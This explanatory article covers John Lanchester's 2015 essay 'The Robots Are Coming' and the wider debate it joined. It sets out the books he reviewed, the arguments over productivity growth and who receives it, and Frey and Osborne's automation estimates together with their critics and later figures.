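# John Lanchester's "The Robots Are Coming" (2015): the essay and the argument over automation and work

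## What the essay argues

"The Robots Are Coming" is an essay about automation and work by the British writer John Lanchester. It appeared in the *London Review of Books* of 5 March 2015, and a German translation, *Die Roboter kommen*, followed later that year. Lanchester is a novelist who also explains finance and technology to general readers. *Whoops!* (2010) is a guide to the 2008 financial crisis, and his novel *Capital* (2012) follows the people of one London street through the same crisis. Automation here means using machines or software to do tasks that people used to do for pay. Lanchester worried that it could remove jobs faster than societies can bear, and he thought the outcome would depend on who owned the machines.

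The essay reviews two American books, *The Second Machine Age*, by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, and *Average Is Over*, by the economist Tyler Cowen. Lanchester takes most of his evidence from the first and a catchphrase from the second, but the remedy he reaches is not central to either book.

### The two books

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's opening chapter accompanies *Will Smarter Computers Lead To A Better World?* (2014), WBUR's radio interview with Brynjolfsson. The chapter begins with the steam engine, which freed production from the limits of human and animal muscle. Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue that computers are now doing the same for mental power, and that after decades of refinement the main pieces are in place for an equally large change. They expect two economic consequences, which they call "bounty" and "spread".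 Bounty is more, better and cheaper goods. Spread is the widening gap between people in wealth, income and mobility, which they expect to grow faster unless governments intervene.

In the interview, Brynjolfsson explained the second effect. Earlier machines mostly complemented people by supplying force, which made human judgement more valuable. Some newer machines can replace that judgement. No economic law guarantees that everyone gains from this, and Brynjolfsson allowed that a majority could lose. The authors propose speeding up the adaptation of skills, organisations and institutions without changing the pace of technology.

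Tyler Cowen's *Average Is Over* (2013) is about the division between winners and losers. Cowen writes that workers will increasingly split into those whose skills complement the computer, who have good prospects, and those whose skills do not, while the steady middle disappears. He attributes this to smarter machines, globalisation and an economy split between stagnant and fast-moving industries, and says these forces are hard to reverse. *Not Afraid of Tyler Cowen?*, a review from the Washington think tank Brookings, highlights the "hyper-meritocracy" he expects to follow, in which employers measure each worker's value with uncomfortable precision and the self-motivated rise. The reviewer found the forecast frighteningly plausible but thought Cowen had ignored social networks. If winners and losers live in separate places and share few institutions, the reviewer argued, motivation alone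 will not move many people from one group to the other.

The books agree about where automation is leading but differ over how much anyone can do about it. Lanchester agrees with them on the first point. He takes from Cowen the prediction that people who can work with intelligent machines will be the top earners. He also makes a pointed joke of Cowen's title, *Average Is Over*, saying that this is bad news for most people, because most people are average.

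### Cheap computers that learn

Lanchester opens with ASCI Red, a supercomputer the United States government commissioned in 1996 to simulate how its nuclear warheads aged, because it had stopped testing them. By 1997 Red could perform 1.8 trillion calculations a second, and it remained the world's most powerful computer until 2000. It took up almost as much room as a tennis court, used as much electricity as 800 houses and cost $55 million. Lanchester had spent the day before writing playing on an equally powerful machine, the Sony PlayStation 3, which went on sale in 2006, fits under a television and cost less than £200 by 2015.

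Lanchester attributes the change to Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noticed that silicon chips were steadily getting more powerful and cheaper, and predicted that this would continue for at least ten years. His prediction implied that by 1975 chips would be 500 times as powerful for the same price. People now usually state the law as a doubling of power every eighteen months, and Lanchester adds that the price halves in the same time. He says the law is a projection from an observation, not a law of nature.

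The price of computing fell further between his two machines than the law predicts. The nine years from 1997 to 2006 contain six eighteen-month periods. If power doubles and price halves in each, a dollar buys 4⁶, or 4,096, times as much computing at the end, and Red's 1.8 teraflops would still cost more than $13,000. The console cost a small fraction of that. Mass production, and a chip designed for graphics instead of weapons physics, presumably explain much of the remaining difference. The example is good evidence that computing had become extremely cheap, but weaker evidence of what caused the drop in price.

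Cheap computers matter more because they can do more than follow instructions. Lanchester's example is Watson, the IBM program that in 2011 beat two record-holding champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and Lanchester reports that a program on his own phone could beat the best player alive. A general-knowledge quiz full of puns and metaphors is a harder test, because calculation alone does not settle what a question means. Watson made some odd mistakes. It placed Toronto in the United States, and when a clue asked for a word meaning both stylish elegance and students who graduate in the same year, it answered "chic" instead of "class". It still finished the two-day match with more than three times the score of its best human opponent.

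Watson relied on machine learning, in which software improves at a task by finding statistical patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. The program tries answers, finds out which are most likely to be right, and adjusts. Fast chips let it repeat this an enormous number of times.

Lanchester's example of the process is Google Translate, which improved by comparing texts that already exist in several languages, not through people compiling vocabulary lists. The official publications of the European Union are an especially rich source. From such texts, the program calculates which wording in one language most probably corresponds to a wording in another. Lanchester calls the 2006 version an impressive joke. By 2015 he found it valuable in a language he did not know, but somewhere between poor and embarrassing on long passages in one he did. At one stage it had stopped improving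 because it was collecting and learning from pages it had translated itself. Google solved the problem, though Lanchester did not know how.

Lanchester's example of Google Translate has held up well. In November 2016 Google moved the service to neural networks, which are layers of simple units whose connections the software adjusts during training. Lanchester described using the new version in an essay on AI for the London Review of Books in December 2025. A text message in Japanese woke him in a hotel in Kobe, and Translate turned it into a clear, complete tsunami warning, including the last line, which explained that it was a drill. He also wrote that he still thought "machine learning" a more accurate name for the technology than "AI".

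Lanchester's account of Google Translate leaves out that the patterns Google found came from other people's work. In *To Replace or Respect*, a review of Brynjolfsson and McAfee's book, the law professor Frank Pasquale points out that programs of this kind learned partly from United Nations documents that human translators had produced and the UN had released into the public domain. Under different copyright rules, those translators might have shared in the proceeds. Lanchester's essay ends on ownership, so leaving this out was a missed opportunity.

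### From the warehouse to the office

Lanchester gives the standard explanation for why robots had long disappointed. Computers are good at what people find difficult but bad at what people find easy, such as seeing a room, remembering it and moving through it at the same time. In 2006 Honda showed off Asimo, a humanoid robot 1.3 metres tall, by having it climb a flight of stairs, but it fell over after two steps.

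Nine years later, Lanchester found nothing funny about the Kiva robots that worked in packing centres. These small, slow, orange machines can lift more than 1.3 tonnes, carry a whole shelving unit at a time and steer around each other by radio. Lanchester writes that people will never do that work again. He then shows what robots could not yet do, using an example that Brynjolfsson and McAfee got from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. On a jam production line, machines fill, close and label the jars, but a person puts the empty jars on the belt, because they arrive loose in boxes of twelve and never sit in quite the same place. People hardly notice this variation, but traditional automation could not cope with it. Many observers expected the next robots to manage it.

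Lanchester's example of Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, is weaker than he makes it look. The company employed about 1.2 million people, and its founder had spoken of installing a million robots. Lanchester concedes that this had not happened but says the plan's existence is what matters. He does not mention, as Cowen does, that Foxconn announced the plan in 2011 and gave itself three years, so the deadline had passed by March 2015. The missed target is a reason to discount announcements of this sort, though it does not refute the forecast.

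Lanchester then turns to office work. He reproduces an Associated Press report on Apple's quarterly results, then reveals that software from a company called Automated Insights generated it from the figures. He ranks its prose below John Updike's and above that of E. L. James, who wrote *Fifty Shades of Grey*. He had also watched, and been impressed by, a program that searched legal documents for relevant matches far more cheaply than people could. Readers were less used to hearing that machines would take over the work of clerks, lawyers, financial analysts, journalists and librarians than that they would take over assembly-line work.

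Most of these cases concern a single task, and in several of them people had already adapted the surroundings to the machine, with barcodes on the shelves or results in a standard format. A job usually involves several tasks. Lanchester handles this better than many writers on the subject, using the example of a worker who spends half of a forty-hour week driving and the other half on loading and paperwork. If the vehicle drives itself, the job survives, but the employer will stop paying for forty hours. Partial automation can therefore hurt workers without eliminating any occupation, and this harm would not show up in a count of lost jobs.

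### Two readings of history

Lanchester says that predictions about what happens next depend on how one reads the past. He complains that economists as a profession neglect history, but exempts the authors he is reviewing.

John Maynard Keynes used the term "technological unemployment" for job loss that occurs when an economy saves labour faster than it finds new uses for it. Economists usually reply, reassuringly, that human wants have no limit, so there will always be more work to do. History supports them, since farming employed 90 per cent of American workers in 1810, about 30 per cent a century later and less than 2 per cent by 2015, yet no permanent mass unemployment followed. Individuals lost their livelihoods, but the economy as a whole created other work, often somewhere else. The economist Robert Gordon adds another reason not to worry, arguing that computers delivered most of their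 gains in productivity, the amount produced per hour worked, decades ago.

The other reading is that the revolution has barely started. James Watt greatly improved the steam engine between 1765 and 1776, but the great age of railways came in the second half of the nineteenth century. Lanchester asks what would follow if the present were a new 1780, several decades after the first successful steam engine of 1712 but well before the first commercial steam railway journey in 1804. He leans towards this view, which is also the view in the books he is reviewing. But he presents it only as a "what if" and offers no test by which a reader in 2015 could have told whether the revolution was just starting or already over.

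The rest of the essay explores the possibility that the second reading is right. Lanchester cites a 2013 estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47 per cent of US employment is in occupations at high risk of being automatable. The speed of the change alarms him more than its size. He expects the gains to go to the owners of the machines, and writes that if driverless cars arrive, the money will go to Google.

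### Who decides

Lanchester then criticizes the technologists, whose tone he finds triumphant and whose forecasts seem to him to leave out politics. He argues that a society that lost so many jobs so quickly might well rebel, and that robots will take all the work only if people let them. He sketches another future in which control of the robots is separate from capital in its present form, machines do the mining and the toilet cleaning, and everyone shares the proceeds. He models it on the world that the Victorian designer and socialist William Morris dreamed of.

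The essay ends with this call for alternative ownership, and Lanchester does not say what form it should take or how to bring it about. He never mentions universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to every citizen for life, though people sometimes describe the essay as a case for it. He made that case in a different essay in July 2019.

The omission is curious, because one of the books he was reviewing discusses the idea. Brynjolfsson and McAfee seriously consider a basic income, as Pasquale notes with approval. They also list, without endorsing it, a national mutual fund that would spread the ownership of capital widely and pay every citizen a dividend. Lanchester ends by complaining that, of the two possible futures, a hyper-capitalist dystopia and a socialist paradise, nobody mentions the second, which is a little unfair to their book.

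The essay is about work and who profits from it. Despite the title, it does not discuss machines escaping human control, and Cowen likewise sets rebellious robots aside as science fiction. Lanchester did consider the danger of a rogue superintelligence in the London Review of Books essay of December 2025. He judged it unlikely, and thought AI was much more likely to automate entry-level office jobs and widen the gap between capital and labour.

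### Later uses of the essay

The German version, translated by Kurt Baudisch, appeared in the fourth issue of *Leviathan* (2015), a Berlin social-science journal. The editors added notes for local readers, pointing out, for example, that German car makers were also working on driverless cars, as Google was. They also supplied summaries in German and English. Both include a prediction of changes in society, but only the German one includes changes in ownership.

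Others quoted or cited the essay briefly. The publisher Norton included Lanchester's words "fascinating book" among the praise for Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *The Second Machine Age*. In 2017 a footnote to a London Review of Books article on Emmanuel Macron's candidacy referred readers back to the essay as Lanchester's piece on "the jobless future".

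## Productivity growth and who receives it

The main skeptic of the robot revolution in Lanchester's essay is Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University. In *Is US Economic Growth Over?* (2012), Gordon compared computers with the inventions of 1875 to 1900, including electric light, the power station, the internal combustion engine and the telephone. The same period brought running water and indoor plumbing, which spared women from carrying tons of water a year. A household can make that change only once, and Gordon thought nothing in the computer age came close to it.

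His argument that computing's big gains are long past begins with the mainframes that took over printing bank statements and telephone bills in the 1960s. Typewriters with a memory then ended much of the retyping in law offices, and the 1980s brought personal computers, cash machines and barcode scanners. All of these saved hours of paid work, while later smartphones and tablets mostly gave people new ways to spend their time, including at work. Even the early gains were hard to find in the figures. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

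Prospect's *Is technology set to steal your job* quotes Gordon accusing Brynjolfsson and McAfee of a "haze of incantations" about gadgets. He called driverless cars minor compared with the car itself, and saw big data as a tool companies use to take customers from one another. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) describe the same outlook applied to AI. On this view, AI is one more layer on top of existing computers and will lead to fewer further inventions than earlier technologies did. They cite some evidence for this view, including that the number of new ideas per researcher has fallen in several fields.

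The growth record partly supports Gordon. American productivity grew by nearly 3 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by about half that in the 2010s, according to Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago. The boom began eight years after Solow's complaint, which counts against the claim that the gains came early. But it lasted only a decade and did not return when smartphones spread.

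### Is it 1780?

Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Cowen answer Gordon with a comparison to steam power, which had very little visible effect on Britain's output in 1780.

They are right about the delay. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), estimated that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830. Its largest contribution, about 0.4 percentage points a year, came between 1850 and 1870, about 75 years after Watt's improved engine. Electricity took less time, about 30 years, to produce its full benefits, Brynjolfsson told Marketplace in *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). He expects AI to take much less time than that because people can use it without special equipment or skills.

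The analogy is far less useful for judging how far along computing is. The first successful steam engine was built in 1712, 68 years before 1780. The same interval from ENIAC, the American electronic computer completed in 1945, ends in 2013, which fits Lanchester's argument. But on that timetable the largest gains from computing would arrive between 2083 and 2103, which nobody in the argument believes. Starting from the microchip or machine learning instead shifts these dates by decades. People also chose steam as an example because it succeeded, and many other inventions with no visible early effect on the economy never had one later.

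Even at its peak, steam's contribution to productivity growth, as Crafts estimates it, was smaller than the ordinary ups and downs of American productivity growth. A technology with a similar effect could be at work now and still be hard to detect in the data.

The comparison with 1780 is also less comforting than it sounds, because early industrial workers waited a long time for their share of the productivity gains. Ryan Avent, who wrote about technology and work for *The Economist*, points out in *Ok Computer* that living standards grew slowly and fitfully, if at all, during the first century of the industrial revolution. He credits the later improvement to unions, political rights, public education and a welfare state as well as to machines.

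### The J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Syverson and the economist Daniel Rock developed a more precise explanation for the delay. They call it the productivity J-curve, after a line that dips before it climbs.

A company that buys a powerful new technology has to train its staff, redesign its procedures and often reorganise itself before the purchase is worth much. Suppose a firm of 100 people moves ten of them from serving customers to redesigning the work. Sales fall by a tenth, and so does measured output per hour. The redesign has lasting value, but accountants do not record it. Syverson notes that if the ten had built an office block instead, it would have counted as output. The error reverses later, when the new way of working produces extra sales and statisticians overstate productivity growth because they see no investment behind those sales.

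For earlier technologies, the three economists found that the understatement could last well over a decade and add up to 10% or more of productivity. This is a good explanation of how Solow's remark can be consistent with the boom of 1995 to 2004. It also makes the optimists' case hard to refute, because they expect slow growth at first. Syverson accepts that even persistently slow growth would not show that AI was having no effect.

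### The record since 2015

Productivity growth has picked up since Lanchester wrote. The figures below cover American businesses outside farming and come from Syverson and two Bureau of Labor Statistics publications, *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
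| 1995 to 2004 | nearly 3.0% | Syverson |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Late 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

A single quarter is a poor guide to productivity growth. US productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, 1.4 per cent in the second and 3.6 per cent in the third, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

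Early estimates can mislead too. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson announced that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". He cited a revision that lowered the count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He put productivity growth for the year at about 2.7 per cent, but the Bureau's August figure was 2.1 per cent. Brynjolfsson had wisely warned that several more periods of growth would be needed to confirm a trend.

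Brynjolfsson bet Gordon $400 that productivity in private business outside farming would grow by an average of more than 1.8 per cent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon thought this unlikely, since he put average growth in the 2010s at 1.1 per cent. McAfee set out these terms in his newsletter *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, where he admits that he should have put "probably" in the title.

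Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Productivity grew by 2.1 per cent a year up to mid-2026 and has had a strong third quarter since, so it needs to grow by only about 1.1 per cent a year from now on for him to win. For Gordon to win, growth over the rest of the decade would have to be slightly lower than in the decade he criticised as weak. A recession or a large revision to the data could still bring that about. Fourteen forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Brynjolfsson a 66 per cent chance (*Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*), which looks low given these figures.

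Winning the $400 would not prove him right about AI. Growth of 2.1 per cent matches the American average since 1947, so a return to normal would be enough to win. The timing also counts against AI as the cause. Syverson dates the faster growth from the middle of 2022, when spending on AI was still small compared with the economy and Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at an unusual rate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judge AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far and think the pickup mostly began before the current generation of AI. They expect large and lasting effects in time.

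Rock's reply, as McAfee reports it, is that the AI now appearing in the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that chatbots are too recent to matter yet. That would vindicate Lanchester, whose essay was about that earlier technology. But it is a conjecture, and Syverson's comparison of industries gives it only weak support. Industries that used more AI in 2025 tended to show a larger rise in their contribution to productivity growth, but the correlation is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Excluding retail, which uses little AI but improved a great deal, more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson cautions that leaving it out is risky.

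All of this is consistent with rapid progress in the technology itself. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say that an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, but they still regard growth above 10 per cent a year as extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 per cent more reasonable, which would be very high compared with the rates in the table above. The evidence so far contradicts Gordon's argument that growth would stay as low as it was in the 2010s, but it does not contradict his larger claim that computers matter less than plumbing and engines did.

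### General Motors and Apple

Lanchester cared less about the size of the productivity gains than about who would get them. His most striking evidence compares profit per worker at two companies. In 1960 the most profitable company in the United States was General Motors, which made $7.6 billion in 2015 money and employed 600,000 people. When Lanchester wrote, it was Apple, which made $89.9 billion with 92,600 employees. Profit per worker had therefore risen from about $12,700 to about $971,000, a 76.65-fold increase.

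Lanchester's division is correct, but he uses the wrong figure for Apple's profit. He gives it as $89.9 billion in one place and $88.9 billion in another, and describes it as annualised. Apple reported a net profit of $39.5 billion for the financial year that ended in September 2014, and $53.4 billion for the following year. Its record quarter at the end of 2014 brought in $18 billion. Even four quarters like that, which Apple could not expect because its sales peak at Christmas, would make only $72 billion.

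| Company | Profit | Workers | Profit per worker, compared with General Motors in 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, Lanchester's figures | $89.9 billion | 92,600 | 76.65 times |
| Apple, year to September 2014 | $39.5 billion | 92,600 | 34 times |
| Apple, year to September 2015 | $53.4 billion | 110,000 | 38 times |
| Apple in 2014, with all of Foxconn's workers | $39.5 billion | 1,292,600 | 2.4 times |

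Correcting the profit halves the ratio, which is still very large. Adding Foxconn's workers, as in the last row, lowers it much further. Foxconn assembles Apple's products, and Lanchester mentions its 1.2 million workers elsewhere in the essay but leaves them out here. General Motors made many of its own parts and assembled its cars in its own factories, so its payroll included the kind of worker whom Apple pays through a supplier. Adding all of Foxconn overcorrects, because it also builds machines for Apple's competitors and General Motors had suppliers of its own. The true ratio lies somewhere between 2.4 and 34. Much of the difference between those numbers comes from moving jobs to another company in another country, not from giving them to robots.

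Full-year profits for 2026 are not yet available, so the most recent comparison uses the 2025 accounts, published early in 2026. Alphabet, which owns Google, had the largest profit, about $132 billion, with about 190,000 employees. After adjusting for the rise of roughly 36 per cent in American consumer prices between 2014 and 2025, Alphabet made about 40 times as much per worker as General Motors did in 1960, a ratio hardly higher than Apple's in 2015. The chip designer Nvidia had the second-largest profit or close to it, about $120 billion, but only about 42,000 employees, so its ratio is about 165. Nvidia does not make its own chips either, but pays other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them.

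A weaker version of Lanchester's point is true. The most profitable companies now need far fewer employees of their own for each dollar they earn. But these companies are by definition unusual, and their accounts don't show how the whole economy divides its income.

### The labour share

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. In the second quarter of 2026 it fell to 52.8 per cent, the lowest level since the American series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). In early 2000 it was 63.9 per cent (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). If workers still received that proportion of what American businesses produce, their pay would be about 21 per cent higher.

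A separate Commerce Department measure, which counts employees' pay and benefits across the whole economy, points the same way. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half of the country's income.

Lanchester has been more right than wrong about who receives the gains, but that does not show that robots are the reason. The labour share falls when pay per hour grows more slowly than the money value of what a worker produces in an hour. That value rises when workers produce more or when prices go up. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hourly pay in American business rose by 3.6 per cent and productivity by 2.1 per cent, while the prices businesses received rose by 4.7 per cent. These figures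 imply that the labour share fell by about 3 per cent, or well over one and a half percentage points. If prices had risen by 2.4 per cent, as they did in 2025, the labour share would have fallen by only about 1 per cent with the same pay rise.

Much of the latest drop, then, looks like wages failing to keep up with inflation. AI may have played some part in that by raising prices. Carollo and colleagues found that the rush to build data centres had pushed up the prices of memory chips and other equipment, and that AI's effects on prices were large enough to raise headline inflation.

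The longer decline needs a different explanation. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates it from 2001, after half a century in which the share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent. Economists disagree about how much machines are to blame. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), attributed about half of the worldwide fall to cheaper equipment, especially computers, which led companies to use more equipment and less labour. David Autor and colleagues, in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), put more weight on the shift of business to a few very successful companies that spend little of their income on wages. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), favoured offshoring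 as an explanation. They also traced about a third of the published American decline to the way statisticians estimate the earnings of the self-employed.

Apple fits all three economic explanations, which is one reason the General Motors calculation cannot show which one is right. The explanations also overlap, since cheap computers help a company grow very large and manage a factory on another continent.

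Automation may also hold down pay without replacing anybody. Avent asks what would happen if a reliable driverless truck went on sale tomorrow. Trucks are expensive, so most companies would keep their existing trucks and drivers, but the drivers would immediately find it harder to ask for more money. Productivity might even fall for a while, as the best drivers left for other work. An economist who measured automation by the number of driverless trucks on the road, or by output per hour, would miss its effect on wages.

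## How many jobs could go, and how fast

Lanchester takes his figure for the jobs at stake from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). Frey, an economist, and Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, wanted to know which American occupations computers could take over. They could not learn this from past employment figures, because few companies had yet adopted the technology, so they combined expert judgement with a statistical model.

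### Where the 47 per cent comes from

Frey and Osborne started with O*NET, a US government database of the tasks and abilities that each occupation requires. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They gave an occupation a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given plenty of data, and a 0 if it could not.

They then took nine O*NET ratings of tasks and conditions that were difficult for computers. Three concern physical work, such as finger dexterity and working in cramped spaces. Two concern creativity, and four concern dealing with people, such as negotiation and caring for others. They trained a program to predict the experts' labels from these ratings, then used it to give each of 702 occupations a score, *f*. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) turns the score into a probability. A score of zero gives 50 per cent,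 and about 0.85 gives 70 per cent, the threshold for high risk.

| Risk | Probability of automation | Share of US employment | Typical occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | above 70% | 47% | office support, transport, production, cashiers, telemarketers |
| Medium | 30% to 70% | 19% | installation, maintenance and repair |
| Low | below 30% | 33% | management, teaching, health care, engineering, science |

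The 702 occupations covered 138 million jobs, so about 65 million were at high risk. Everyone in an occupation counted the same way, so raising its score from 69 to 71 per cent would move all its workers into the high-risk group.

To check the model, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the 70 labels, tested it on the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation that the experts had labelled automatable and one that they had not, the model rated the first as more likely to be automatable about 89 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the model reproduced the experts' labels, but not that the labels were right.

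Frey and Osborne called the jobs potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and said they had not tried to estimate how many would actually go. They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs that might appear.

Lanchester first reports the estimate correctly, as a share of jobs that are "potentially automatable", but later treats it as 47 per cent of jobs disappearing in two decades. A month after his essay, Sue Halpern also turned the estimate into jobs that "could be lost", in The New York Review of Books. Lanchester's change is more serious because his argument about speed needs a number of lost jobs and a deadline, and Frey and Osborne had supplied neither.

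### Farm workers and horses

Farming's share of American employment fell by about 60 percentage points in the century after 1810, or 0.6 points a year. If 47 per cent of jobs were lost in twenty years, the average would be 2.35 points a year, almost four times as fast.

The comparison with farming is even less reassuring than it looks, because the number of American farm workers kept rising until about 1910. Farming's share of jobs fell because other work grew faster, and much of the adjustment came from farmers' children taking jobs in town. Twenty years is less than half a working life, so on Lanchester's timetable many people would lose the occupation they trained for.

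Losing sixty-five million jobs over twenty years would be 3.25 million a year, but American employers already lay off or dismiss around 20 million workers in an ordinary year. Most of those workers find another job, often in the same line of work. A cashier who loses a job at one shop can apply to the next, unless shops no longer employ cashiers. So the danger depends on how quickly new kinds of work appear, which Frey and Osborne did not try to measure.

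The economist Wassily Leontief thought there was no guarantee that new jobs would appear for displaced workers. Fabius Maximus (2015), a blog that reprinted part of Lanchester's essay, quotes Leontief's comparison of workers with horses, whose role in farming tractors first reduced and then eliminated. Leontief thought it was as wrong to say that a displaced worker must be able to find a job in another industry as it was to say the same of a displaced horse.

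Brynjolfsson and McAfee recounted the history of horses in a 2015 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, six times as many as in 1840, despite the arrival of the railway. By 1960 it had about three million horses. So even if one technology creates work for horses or people for decades, the next may not. But Leontief's argument shows only that mass unemployment is possible. Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, and their demand for new products can create jobs.

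If jobs had disappeared at a steady 2.35 percentage points a year, more than a quarter of those that existed in 2015 would be gone by now. Nothing close to that has happened, and the United States has over 20 million more jobs than in 2013. Frey and Osborne made no forecast that these figures could refute. But losses are far behind the pace in Lanchester's version, and for it to come true, most of them would have to happen in the eight years or so that remain.

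### The critics

*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) is the best-known challenge to the 47 per cent estimate. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected that machines usually take over tasks, not entire occupations, and that two people with the same job title may do quite different work. They kept Frey and Osborne's general approach but applied it to individual workers, using an international survey of what people do at work. They found that many workers in supposedly high-risk occupations do things that are hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face.

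On this basis only 9 per cent of American jobs were automatable. The average for the 21 rich countries in the study was the same, with a low of 6 per cent in Korea and a high of 12 per cent in Austria. Arntz and colleagues added that even these jobs might survive, because companies adopt technology slowly, workers can switch to other tasks, and new technology also creates jobs.

The gap between 47 and 9 percent shows how much the answer depends on the method, but it does not show that 9 is right. Frey and Osborne later replied with the example of lamplighters, who carried ladders through the streets to light gas lamps. Nobody built a robot that could climb a lamp post. Electric lights made the job so simple that children could do it, and then a substation switched on the whole street. An economist counting the tasks a machine could perform would have judged the lamplighter's job safe. The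 reply is strong, and it also applies to the Kiva robots, which succeeded in warehouses that people had rearranged for them.

In *Automation*, the sociologist Judy Wajcman (2017) reviewed *The Second Machine Age* and three other books about the future, and criticised the whole genre. She complained that writers endlessly repeated the 47 per cent figure despite heavy criticism of the method. She found vivid stories about clever machines where she wanted evidence, and saw little convincing evidence that large-scale technological unemployment was happening or about to happen. Lanchester's essay is open to the complaint about vivid stories, since it includes a quiz-show computer and a falling robot.

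Wajcman thought digital technology was producing worse jobs, not fewer. Companies such as Google and Amazon relied on many insecure, badly paid workers, often hired through subcontractors, to clean data, rate pages and filter out pornography. Lanchester's comparison of Apple with General Motors leaves out subcontracted workers too, by not counting those at Foxconn.

In the New Left Review in 2019, the economic historian Aaron Benanav offered a rival explanation for the shortage of good jobs. He listed four propositions behind what he called the automation discourse: that machines are already displacing workers, that this will lead to an almost fully automated society, that the result will be a nightmare for people who must work to live, and that only a universal basic income can prevent it. In his 2015 essay, Lanchester shares the worry about people who must work to live but does not propose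 a universal basic income.

Benanav blames weak output growth for the poor demand for labour. If output grows by 3 per cent a year and productivity by 2 per cent, employers need about 1 per cent more work each year. If output growth drops to 1 per cent while productivity growth stays the same, they need about 1 per cent less, even though machines are improving no faster than before. If robots were replacing workers on a large scale, productivity should be growing unusually fast, but Benanav pointed out that its growth had been slowing.

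This explanation is more convincing than automation for the years before 2019, but it fits recent American experience less well. In 2025, output kept growing while employers added very few jobs. A sharp fall in immigration explains some of the weak job growth, so 2025 is not clear evidence for automation either.

In the New Statesman in 2023, Benanav also argued that predictions about ChatGPT and jobs reused Frey and Osborne's faulty method. He was right that a score for what software might do is not a forecast of employment. But his 2019 examples of what machines could not do are now badly out of date. He wrote, for instance, that self-driving cars could not drive without human intervention.

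### What Frey and Osborne changed their minds about

In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne asked whether their estimate of ten years earlier had underestimated what machines could do. In 2013 they had treated creative work, social skill and physical work in untidy surroundings as safe from automation, and had rated journalists, scientists, software engineers and architects as low risk. By 2023 they thought software could potentially automate almost any task people could do remotely, and could produce new combinations of existing ideas. Work that depended on meeting people in person still seemed safe to them.

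Frey and Osborne did not expect widespread job losses, and compared AI that writes with Uber. With satellite navigation, drivers no longer had to know a city's streets, so more people could compete for fares. Frey and two colleagues had found that drivers' hourly earnings fell by 10 per cent when Uber entered a city, but the number of jobs did not fall. Frey and Osborne expected AI to help average writers and designers undercut better ones in the same way, and beginners to gain most.

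Their technical forecast was poor. They suggested that the best possible language model of this type might not be much better than those of 2023. AI systems solved 4.4 per cent of one set of software engineering problems in 2023 and 71.7 per cent in 2024.

### Drivers, translators and call centres

Driverless cars were Lanchester's main example of a technology that could suddenly remove a familiar job. In 2013 Frey and Osborne also put most transport workers at high risk, but by 2023 they doubted that companies would soon use AI where a mistake could kill someone. They were too cautious about that, because at the start of 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was selling more than 400,000 driverless taxi rides a week in American cities.

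The effect on employment is still small. If a full-time driver carries about 100 fares a week, Waymo was doing the work of roughly 4,000 drivers. In England, the Department for Transport counted about 381,000 licensed taxi and minicab drivers in 2024, well above the number in 2015. Parliament passed a law on self-driving vehicles in 2024, and the government planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027. Lanchester was right that the cars would work and about which company would lead, but drivers have kept their jobs for longer than his essay suggested.

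Translation is a better test, because Google Translate has been free to use for twenty years. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared 695 local labour markets in the United States. They found that translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more, and estimated that the country would otherwise have gained about 28,000 more translators' jobs. A count of redundancies would miss this effect, because it leaves out the many people who might have become translators but never did.

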